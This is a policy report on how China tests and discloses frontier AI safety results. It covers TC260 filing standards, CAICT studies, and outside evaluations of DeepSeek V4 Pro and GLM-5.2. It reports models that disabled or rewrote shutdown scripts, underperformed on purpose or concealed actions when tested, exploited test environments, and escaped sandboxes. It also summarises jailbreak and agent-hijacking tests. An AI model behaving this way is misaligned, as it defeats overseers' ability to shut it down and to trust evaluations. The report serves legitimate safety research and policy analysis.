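*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 study that found many company commitments too vague to check, also scored each framework on its commitments to share evaluation results. The scores ranged from 0% to 77%. Most of the companies had signed the same Seoul text, so the range suggests that they interpreted "public transparency" very differently.

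These scores are based on companies' written policies and do not measure what the companies later published. A company could score 77% and publish none of the reports it had promised, or score 0% and publish a detailed system card with each model. The study also does not cover DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba or Mistral, which had no frameworks to score. The December scores are out of date for at least Anthropic and Meta, which rewrote their frameworks in 2026.

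Companies' conduct sometimes differs from their promises. Z.ai missed its Seoul deadline for publishing a framework, yet its GLM-5.3 came closest to a full evaluation among the Chinese launches. Grading conduct would require listing the reports each company was due to publish, with their due dates, and checking which ones appeared.

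## China: test results filed with regulators under TC260 standards

Chinese law requires companies to test a chatbot before launch and submit the results to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The CAC publishes a list of the services it has approved but not their test results. The tests mostly check for banned content and cover little of what dangerous capability evaluations measure. A developer that only posts a model's weights for download does not have to file anything.

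### How a chatbot gets its filing number

A company that trains its own model and offers a chatbot to the Chinese public is subject to the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC and six other government bodies issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity". In practice this covers almost any chatbot open to the public.

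The company first assesses itself or hires someone else to do it. The assessment compares the company's training data, its model's answers and its safety measures with TC260's basic security requirements, and gives a conclusion on each item with supporting evidence. If the company does the assessment itself, its legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of checking legality must all sign the report.

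The company then submits the report to the CAC's provincial office in Zhejiang, along with its user agreement, data labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and bank of test questions. Officials there try the model themselves and, if they are satisfied, send the file to the CAC in Beijing for another review. The test results therefore get more checking than most published system cards, because the regulator does not have to rely on the company's own scores.

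An approved service gets a filing number, which the company has to display to users. The CAC also adds the service to a public list that gives its name, province, company, filing number and date. Baidu's number for Ernie Bot, for example, is Beijing-WenXinYiYan-20230821. The CAC had approved 302 services by the end of 2024. Companies that build an app on somebody else's approved model complete a simpler registration with the provincial office.

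The public list does not include scores, failed applications or anything a company had to fix before approval. Article 19 of the 2023 rules requires anyone who takes part in assessments and inspections to keep trade secrets confidential, which would make it risky for a reviewer to reveal a poor score.

When a developer says nothing, readers usually can't tell whether anyone ran tests. If a service is on the list, somebody ran the required tests and the regulator accepted the results. But that only helps readers who care about what the tests measure.

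### What the tests measure

TC260 published its basic security requirements as a technical document in February 2024 and later turned them into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. Regulators use the requirements to judge applications for a filing number, so companies that want one have good reason to comply, even though the "T" marks the standard as recommended rather than mandatory.

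The table gives the main pass marks from the 2024 document, on which TC260 built the national standard.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, scanned by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers to test questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
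| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every question that sounds political. The company also needs a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions.

The test questions must cover 31 risks. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, harming the country's image, promoting terrorism and spreading pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as their privacy. The remaining two are inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. The question bank must contain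 at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the other 14.

The TC260 standards have no separate category for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A tester could include a request for a bomb recipe under terrorism, or a request for a computer virus under the catch-all category for other illegal content, and the model would pass by refusing. This is a fairly shallow test of safeguards. Testers don't give the model hacking tools and a practice network, so a model that could take over a company's systems in two of ten attempts could still get full marks.

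The 2024 document told companies to pay attention to models that might deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, and to the risk that someone could use a model to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. It set no test for any of these risks. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that the first draft of the national standard in May 2024 did not specify long-term risks. The final version also concentrated on current harms, according to AI Safety in China.

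CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, wrote in November 2025 that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese evaluations focus more on whether a model complies with domestic laws, policies and values, according to AI Safety in China.

A newer project looks similar. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reports that another institute led by the industry ministry began recruiting companies in July 2026 to build a safety benchmark. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the filing requirements. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. None directly measures what a model could help an attacker do.

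Zhang Linghan, a law professor who has helped draft a proposed AI law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that Chinese rules for frontier AI do not require regular red-teaming and mainly depend on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

### Releases that need no filing

The 2023 rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. They do not apply to a company that uses a model only internally, a university that studies one, or a developer that serves only customers abroad. They also do not cover open-weight releases, because posting model weights for download does not count as providing a service.

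If the Hangzhou company releases its model's weights and also opens a chatbot, it needs a filing number only for the chatbot, which it can still monitor and repair. The weights don't need one, even though users who download them can remove the refusals that the filing tests check.

Leading Chinese experts defended this arrangement in a 2025 *Science* article, arguing that exempting research and open-sourcing helps innovation. The writers include the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws and staff from Alibaba and DeepSeek, two companies that have published little safety data. But according to AI Safety in China, they also suggested "a more cautious approach" to frontier models because of possible extreme misuse, and urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" in showing that their safety measures work.

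According to AI Safety in China, Tongji University legal scholars Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe found that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-weight models or track their spread, and proposed a permanent national centre to do both. The centre would sort models into tiers by capability and by how widely they circulate. The scholars did not think open models urgently needed regulation yet, but warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change that.

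Chinese officials have so far allowed the release of the country's most capable models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that Beijing did not regard the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. That may be right, but it assumes officials had evidence about the models' capabilities. No rule required the developers to collect any, so officials may not have known what the models could do.

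The exemption may not last in its present form. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says the government may introduce different rules for different tiers of model. New AI export controls followed in October 2026, though Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* judged that they would not end open-weight releases.

### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

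TC260's filing standard covered only content, but its AI Safety Governance Framework addresses much larger dangers. TC260 has published a version of the framework every September since 2024. Each version lists risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures and includes advice for developers, service providers and users.

Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024 and already included frontier risks, such as weapons misuse and the possibility that AI might one day escape human control, as AI Safety in China reported at the time. It called for developers to run safety tests regularly and write detailed test reports, but did not call for anyone to publish those reports. It also called for service providers to make their products' capabilities and limitations public, and for developers and authorities to share information about risks.

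Version 2.0, from September 2025, gave these dangers more space. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes its warning that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and its proposal to keep sensitive data on those subjects out of training. The framework also suggested emergency shut-off mechanisms for extreme situations. It was the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of open-weight models, but Sheehan and Singer found its remedy unsatisfying because it only called for stronger assessment of how flaws spread from a base model to products built on it.

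Version 2.0 called for a national AI safety assessment system. It also introduced a way of grading risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how many people use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists the five levels, from low to extremely serious. The scale could later be used to decide which models need tougher tests, but version 2.0 did not require disclosure at any level.

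Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026, after preparing it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance. The new version covers agents much more extensively and includes a passage directly relevant to whether test results can be trusted.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that a model may deceive the people evaluating it and hide its real abilities. Citing industry reports, it describes models that noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a better evaluation. In other cases, models trying to raise their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and intruded into real systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour casts doubt on the validity of safety evaluations.

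*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months. A filing process that scores a sample of answers has little protection against this, because the regulator would see the answers but would not know whether the model behaves the same way with ordinary users.

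Version 3.0 also criticizes the makers of closed models for designing their safety mechanisms alone, with opaque rules that outsiders struggle to audit or verify. It lists the lack of any way to fix every copy among the weaknesses of open-weight models.

On state television, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write the framework, described its approach to testing. The approach combines company self-assessment, third-party verification and spot checks by regulators, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Each step could catch a dishonest or careless company, but none makes the results public.

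Another official, Wang Zhiwei of a CAC technical centre, told the same programme that China urgently needs regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. He said this three years after the filing rules took effect.

None of the three frameworks is binding. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) quotes the legal scholar Wen Yuheng as saying that version 3.0 is not mandatory but is a benchmark regulators may follow when supervising companies. Wen also thinks companies can win users' trust by adopting its recommendations. Companies therefore have a reason to follow the recommendations, but little reason to report that a model failed a test.

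TC260 can turn advice into rules fairly quickly. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework came out, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it. By October 2025, some standards for labelling AI-generated content were in force. Ten days after version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese frameworks to become binding standards much faster than comparable American guidance.

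### A new working group and an unfinished AI law

On 20 March 2026 TC260 set up an AI Safety Working Group (WG9). An older group had handled AI along with other new technologies such as quantum computing. WG9's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute that runs dangerous capability tests. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cyber emergency centre CNCERT, a research institute of the police ministry and a state centre for evaluating information security.

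At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and raised the idea of countries recognising each other's test results. The priorities TC260 announced on 4 April were less ambitious. According to AI Safety in China, they cover agents, safety guardrails, human-like chatbots, data protection, the grading of AI applications and ways to assess how mature a company's security is. The list does not include a standard for dangerous capability evaluations, though guardrails and agents are related topics.

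In September 2025 TC260 published a guide to AI emergencies, with four levels of severity, under which service providers should notify regulators of significant incidents. The guide covers banned content, data leaks and attacks on AI systems, and its examples include a model that shares hacking techniques. It does not mention loss of control or help with biological weapons. It also covers only incidents, so it would not apply when a company finds a dangerous capability in the laboratory before anyone has misused it.

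A general AI law could fill that gap, but China does not have one. The State Council, China's cabinet, announced plans for a law in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. When China revised its Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, it added an article promising better risk monitoring and safety oversight. According to AI Safety in China, the article created no new duties for AI developers.

Legal scholars have meanwhile written their own drafts of a general AI law. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who leads one of the two main drafting groups, wants the State Council to be able to suspend the development or deployment of an extremely dangerous system. In early 2026 his academy outlined a new version of its model law that would have developers monitor and assess extreme risks throughout a model's life. More expert drafts had appeared by October. None of the drafts has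 legal force, and Zhou acknowledges that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs such a law now.

Support from China's leadership became clearer in July 2026, when President Xi Jinping called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems for AI, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). An early warning system needs test results, so such a law could easily require developers to report them to the government. Xi did not suggest in the speech that the public would see them.

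### CAICT's results without names

CAICT publishes bad results, but usually without naming the models. In July 2025, for example, it evaluated 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated two as high risk.

The tests measured errors and misuse. Non-experts who asked the models for attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have caused real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used more advanced tricks to get past their safeguards, and resisted 53.7% of requests to turn existing code into a malicious version. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT warned that such models could enable wide-scale cyberattacks without human operators.

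These serious findings come from an institute under a Chinese ministry, which shows that the Chinese state does not suppress all bad news about Chinese AI. But an average over 15 models does not help a hospital choose between two of them, and it puts little pressure on the company whose model did worst.

The longer report that includes this study is often no more specific. ChinAI quotes a finding that harmful output from "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" rose by 200%, or tripled, when testers tried to provoke it. The quoted finding doesn't include the model's name or the starting rate. CAICT was more open about DeepSeek's R1. In a joint test with the financial technology company Ant Group, it found sensitive content in 6% of the model's reasoning, which users often see.

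Anonymity probably helps CAICT get companies to take part. It recruits them through the China AI Industry Alliance and invited them to register for its 2026 tests. It planned to issue certificates and publicise results after testing in June and July. Companies have good reason to advertise a certificate but not a failure, so the public could see mostly favourable results even if the programme names the companies that pass.

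In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark, but the tests it announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. According to AI Safety in China, it was unclear when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results.

### The 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities

China has much stricter disclosure rules for software flaws. The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities, in force since September 2021, require a product's maker to report a security flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. Researchers who find a flaw generally may not publish it before the maker has a fix, unless the authorities have assessed the case. They may not publish tools made for exploiting it or give unpublished details to any foreign organisation or individual other than the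 product's maker.

Officials take the reporting duty seriously. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division discovered a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on a vast number of servers. Following international custom, the engineer told the American foundation that maintains the software. The industry ministry suspended a cybersecurity partnership with the division for six months because the division had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

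The rules do not mention AI models. They clearly cover ordinary software around a model, such as an app or an agent program, and the industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning about OpenClaw in February 2026. A jailbreak is harder to classify, because a lawyer could call it a security flaw in a product, but it could equally be a weakness in how the model learned to behave, which no simple patch removes. A dangerous capability is even less like a security flaw, because a model that can plan a cyberattack is working as designed.

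In practice, researchers in China have published weaknesses in named models. A group at Peking University found that a short, odd prompt about the distance between two paths in a tree could make DeepSeek's R1 reason endlessly, and a Chinese security site covered the finding. This is only one, fairly harmless case, but it suggests that the rules do not forbid all such publication.

The rules matter more when a model finds real flaws in other companies' software during a cyber test. A Chinese developer could presumably still announce that its model had found 40 unknown flaws, but it could not give the unpublished details to a foreign evaluator who wanted to check the claim, unless that evaluator made the software. More of the evidence falls under this restriction as a model gets better at hacking.

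### Could the filing system cover dangerous capabilities?

The simplest way for China to require dangerous capability tests would be to add them to the filing process. The CAC already requires companies to test their models before launch and submit their test questions. It also tries the models itself and can withhold approval. Companies must already show that their chatbots avoid 31 kinds of unwelcome content, so the CAC could presumably also make them run a test of cyber capabilities and report the score.

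China also has experts who can run these tests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a report from Shanghai AI Lab, updates a 2025 assessment that covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. The update covers five areas, omitting biological and chemical risks. The lab also helped build a benchmark in which models attack several machines protected by real defences. In a separate study, it found that more than half of 21 models tended towards uncontrolled self-replication in its scenarios. The lab's director chairs TC260's working group, so the experts who run these tests are already close to those who write the standards.

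Such a duty would also fit the government's stated aims. Xi has asked for early warning, and TC260 has written about weapons and loss of control. Using the filing system would also be far quicker than passing a new AI law.

Adding a biology test to the TC260 standards would probably not be enough, because developers currently have to file test results only if they offer a service to the public. A developer could still post the weights of a model that failed the test. To cover such releases, the government would have to require filing whenever weights are released, or perhaps whenever training uses more than a set amount of computing power.

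The pass marks would have to change too. A chatbot can answer 15 of 300 forbidden questions and still pass, which may be tolerable for insults or political rumours but is not for weapons. If each reworded request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a person who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Regulators would also need a threshold for the model's underlying ability, and a version of the model that does not refuse requests so that they can measure it.

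It is also unclear who would check the results. Provincial officials can judge whether an answer insults a national hero, but they would need quite different training to judge a 32-step network attack. Sheehan and Singer thought in 2025 that China's evaluation system for frontier risks lagged behind America's. AI Frontiers found that the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, was designed mainly to represent China abroad and could not yet carry out significant evaluations of its own.

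The larger doubt is whether the government wants this enough. Control of political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far, and in Chinese policy documents the word *anquan* means both safety and security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against assuming that Chinese officials who use the word share Western researchers' concerns. In November 2025 CAICT gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* found that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and was content to keep its influence through TC260's yearly updates. Version 3.0 and Xi's speech suggest that attitudes have changed since then, but neither has changed what a company must file.

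Even if the filing requirements were fully extended to dangerous capability tests, developers would report the results only to the regulator. The CAC might learn that a model can help make a weapon, while users, foreign governments and other laboratories would see only the model's name, filing number and date. The CAC could add a column to its public list showing which dangerous capability tests a developer had run, without revealing any sensitive detail. Publishing the outcomes would be a bigger step, especially for models that failed, because the list does not include those models.

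## DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2: risk findings published by outside testers

In 2026, outside evaluators published detailed risk findings about two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. DeepSeek paid for the tests of its model and gave up any right to change the findings. The US government downloaded GLM-5.2 and tested it without giving Z.ai a say. Both evaluators found serious weaknesses in the models' safeguards, but they also reported some results that reflected well on the developers.

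### The report DeepSeek paid for

DeepSeek released version 0813 of V4 Pro, its flagship model, on 13 August 2026, according to it-daily's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* (2026). The consultancy Concordia AI posted its findings on 26 November, 15 weeks later. That delay is two and a half times the 42-day median that SemiAnalysis found for Chinese results published after launch.

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Concordia tested the model both with filters, as a commercial service might run it, and with no safeguard except the model's own training, which is roughly what someone gets by downloading the weights. It compared the results with those of DeepSeek's April version of V4 Pro, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

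The capability results were fairly reassuring. V4 Pro trailed the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might make certain laboratory tasks easier for people without the relevant knowledge. It was worse than its predecessor at covert manipulation because its attempts were easier to spot. It was also much more reluctant than its predecessor to persuade people on harmful topics, but still clearly less reluctant than the other developers' models.

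Concordia put the model in situations where a script was going to shut it down. Without filters, the model rewrote the script in 40% of the relevant cases so that it could keep running. With filters, it did so in 12%.

Concordia AI urges caution about the 40% figure because V4 Pro often recognised that it was being tested, particularly on the shutdown benchmark. The model may have behaved better than usual as a result, or treated the scenario as fictional and done something it otherwise would not, so the true rate could be higher or lower. Concordia also caught the model searching for answers or exploiting flaws in the test environment instead of solving the problems. It found few exact shortcuts, but this behaviour could inflate capability scores.

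Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, got a very similar result when it tested a different DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash, in October. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent. When Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2%. The model therefore seems to have disabled the software mainly to finish its task, and the Fangcun researchers wrote that "its drive to finish the job can still override caution". The similarity between 39% and 40% may be a coincidence, since the models and tests differed. V4.1 Flash also often appeared to recognise that it was being tested.

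V4 Pro's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area, when Concordia used jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's responses. Filters raised the scores under attack by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. With filters on, the model was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. DeepSeek can run filters on its own service but cannot make others run them. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* lists the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and alter it.

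These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do. Concordia worked only through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to a model, so it did not retrain the model to remove its refusals. FAR.AI, an American research group, had already called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle after an earlier stress test (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

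### How independent was Concordia?

DeepSeek did not design, run, interpret or approve the tests, and it agreed with Concordia in advance on a fee that did not depend on the results. DeepSeek therefore could not suppress a bad result or pay more for a good one. Concordia later published several findings unfavorable to DeepSeek, which is the best evidence that these terms worked.

This outside testing still has weaknesses. A consultancy that hopes its client will hire it again may have a reason to soften its findings. DeepSeek also chose which model to submit and when. V4 Pro was far enough behind the frontier that DeepSeek ran little risk of a finding like the one OpenAI had to announce about Astra. Concordia had less access than the evaluators who now work inside some American companies.

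Fangcun took no money, free computing or special access from DeepSeek, and its findings were in the press 11 days after the model's release. But an evaluator that works this way needs other funding and can test only what the developer offers to the public.

The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Tencent have both invited outside testers. Tencent worked with two safety firms, Fangcun and Alice, to test its Hy4 model before release, according to Stan.

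### DeepSeek's new rules for releasing weights

On 3 December, a week after Concordia's report, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy. It had no such policy when the Future of Life Institute graded it in the summer. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the policy refers to red lines from a framework by Concordia and Shanghai AI Lab. Concordia therefore helped write a standard that its client adopted, which makes it a slightly awkward judge of DeepSeek's compliance.

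DeepSeek now needs separate approvals to offer a model online and to release its weights. Before releasing any weights, it has to test the model without the filters of its online service, the setting in which Concordia found the most trouble. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how DeepSeek sorts models into three tiers in each area of risk:

| Tier | Capability in the area | Condition for releasing the weights |
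|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the best open-weight model | The model passes the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At or above the best open-weight model, but below the best closed models | DeepSeek also checks the model against its red lines, applies strict safeguards and gets its ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the best closed models | The committee approves, and tests show a sufficient margin between the remaining risk and the red lines |

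V4 Pro would presumably be L1 in every area, since Concordia found it behind the best open-weight model in all five. DeepSeek could then release the weights without asking the committee. This is sensible in that a weaker model adds little danger if people can already download a more capable one. But whenever a rival releases a more dangerous model, DeepSeek can release a more dangerous one as L1. If other developers adopt the same rule, each release will make the next one easier.

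The policy also does little for public disclosure about L3 models. DeepSeek will keep an internal record of why it considered such a release safe, which outsiders cannot check.

### CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days later. But it gives Z.ai's stock market value as of 17 July, so CAISI probably finished the public version at least nine days after that date. Even so, CAISI, which tests models for the US government, was much faster than the evaluator DeepSeek had hired.

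CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, both overall and in cyber tasks. It was similar in general ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and in cyber ability to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. One cyber test gave models points for how far they got towards a working attack on each of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available points, Claude Opus 4.8 38% and Mythos Preview 57%.

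GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a user worded a request. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten of the browser tasks, which required it to develop an attack step by step with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models.

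Several findings favoured Z.ai. CAISI tried to hijack agents running on GLM-5.2 by hiding malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of the public attacks it used succeeded. Attacks tailored to each model took longer to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but less time than against closed American ones. Public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers to dangerous questions less detailed. By comparison, NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, reported in 2025 that DeepSeek's most secure model at the time had complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% for American models.

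The table compares what Z.ai had published with what CAISI found.

| Subject | Z.ai's own benchmark results | What CAISI found |
|---|---|---|
| General ability and coding | Published, with a claim to be the strongest open-source model for coding | Probably the best open-weight model, but behind the American frontier |
| Cyber capability | None | Probably the best open-weight model, but well behind the best closed ones |
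| Resistance to agent hijacking | None | Probably better than other open-weight models |
| Safeguards against misuse | None | Mixed in cyber tasks; weaker than American models in biology |

Z.ai published coding results, which help sell a model to programmers, and placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that Z.ai could not have used in training. Z.ai reported no results on hijacking, but the model did well in that area, so the omission was not a sign of bad results.

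CAISI's comparison of safeguards with American models was not quite even, because it left the American developers' filters on and ran GLM-5.2 without any. This fairly tests what happens when a company runs GLM-5.2 on its own servers, but Z.ai's hosted service may be safer, and CAISI acknowledges that results there could differ. CAISI also did not remove the refusals trained into GLM-5.2, as people who download the weights can, so it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

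### Testing a model without asking its developer

CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test the model. It downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not read the test questions, block CAISI's account or change the model during testing. CAISI reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly. Another government would need powerful chips and skilled staff to test the model in the same way, but it would not need the developer's help.

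By contrast, CAISI measured the full abilities of the closed models Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 using versions with the outer filters switched off, which only Anthropic and OpenAI could supply.

Anyone who doubts a capability result on an open-weight model can download the weights and repeat the test. Both main cyber benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 assessment are public. CAISI keeps its hijacking test and its lists of dangerous questions private, which stops developers from training on them but also means that Z.ai cannot check those results.

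Outside testers also cannot learn from a model's weights what its developer knew. CAISI could find out that GLM-5.2 never refused the browser tasks, but only Z.ai can disclose whether it had discovered this before release and gone ahead anyway.

This kind of testing will last only as long as developers keep publishing weights. Fedasiuk (2026) argues in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models are unlikely to remain freely downloadable. DeepSeek's policy already allows for a model that it offers online without ever releasing the weights. A foreign evaluator could still test such a model through a public API, as Fangcun did with V4.1 Flash, but it would normally have to leave the developer's filters on, and the developer could cut off its access.

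### Chinese evaluators that name models

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia both name the models when they publish bad results, while CAICT usually withholds the names. Shanghai AI Lab sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Models in the yellow zone require stronger safeguards and controlled release, and development or deployment should be suspended for those in the red zone. In 2025 the lab could not rule out that most of the models it had tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. It also found that safety scores for cyberattacks, manipulation and collusion between AI systems were gradually getting worse in newer models.

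Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, runs a public risk monitor that gives each model a Risk Index, where a higher number means more danger. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* reports that the highest index rose over one year by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Two American model families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, stayed consistently low. Three Chinese families, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen, had early spikes and then improved on cyberattack risk.

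The monitor's later findings were worse. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but that progress on loss-of-control safety had stalled. It launched a second version of the monitor on 19 July, and in August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Some of the increase may come from changes to the monitor.

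Unlike a system card, these projects let readers compare developers on one scale, and they can test a developer's models even if it publishes no results. But they test from the outside, mostly after release, and cannot show what the developer's own tests found.

### How the findings reached Congress

On 20 November 2026, six days before Concordia posted its report, the chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a 50-page report on Chinese open-weight models. It followed a seven-month inquiry into how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use such models. In the headline of its announcement, *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the House Select Committee on China accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its AI.

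In the foreword, the chairmen of that committee and the House Homeland Security Committee compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which spread because it was cheap and worked well, and which Congress later paid $5 billion to replace. They also cite NIST's finding that a model from Zhipu, as they still call Z.ai, was the most capable open-weight model yet at cyber tasks. An American developer they cite, presumably one of Zhipu's competitors, reported in September that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. The chairmen add that anyone can strip out the safeguards for a few thousand dollars. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report put the cost at about $4,400 and said the model's refusal rate fell from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

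The chairmen have a reasonable basis for concern. They point to breaches at several South Korean banks this autumn in which the attacker reportedly used a DeepSeek model. But people can also strip the safeguards from American open-weight models, and one of the report's 12 recommendations is to build more of those (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The test results alone would not justify treating the two differently, but the chairmen have other reasons, including Beijing's influence over Chinese developers and evidence that those developers copied American models.

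Old test results can also be used in political debate long after a developer has replaced the model. In 2025 NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528, then DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The US commerce secretary warned that relying on DeepSeek's models is "dangerous and shortsighted" (Ticong, 2025). In June 2026, after DeepSeek had released V4 Pro, the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) published a report on the security risks of Chinese AI. The Washington Times (2026) quoted the report's claim, in the present tense, that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" to follow such instructions.

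### Does this discourage Chinese developers from disclosing?

Some Chinese readers see these reports as hostile lobbying. The Chinese magazine Beijing Cultural Review published a translation of the CNAS report in September 2026. The magazine wrote in its introduction that the "security threats" in the report ultimately served to lobby the American state to suppress China. An executive who agrees has an obvious reason to keep a bad result private, because American politicians might quote it for years and leave out any good results.

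DeepSeek and Z.ai do not fit this explanation very well. DeepSeek hired Concordia after American officials had already used CAISI's 2025 findings against it. Z.ai published no safety results that CAISI could find for GLM-5.2, but it came closer to a full evaluation at launch with its later GLM-5.3 than any other major Chinese developer. Foreign criticism may even have encouraged both companies to disclose more, though Chinese expectations were changing at the same time and two companies are too few to separate the causes. The House report is too recent to have had much effect. Concordia's report came out six days later, but DeepSeek had already given up the right to stop it.

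A developer that publishes its weights also gains little by staying silent, because CAISI can test the model anyway and will choose what to emphasise. DeepSeek at least ensured, by commissioning its own report, that an evaluator would test the model with filters on, and the model did much better in that condition.

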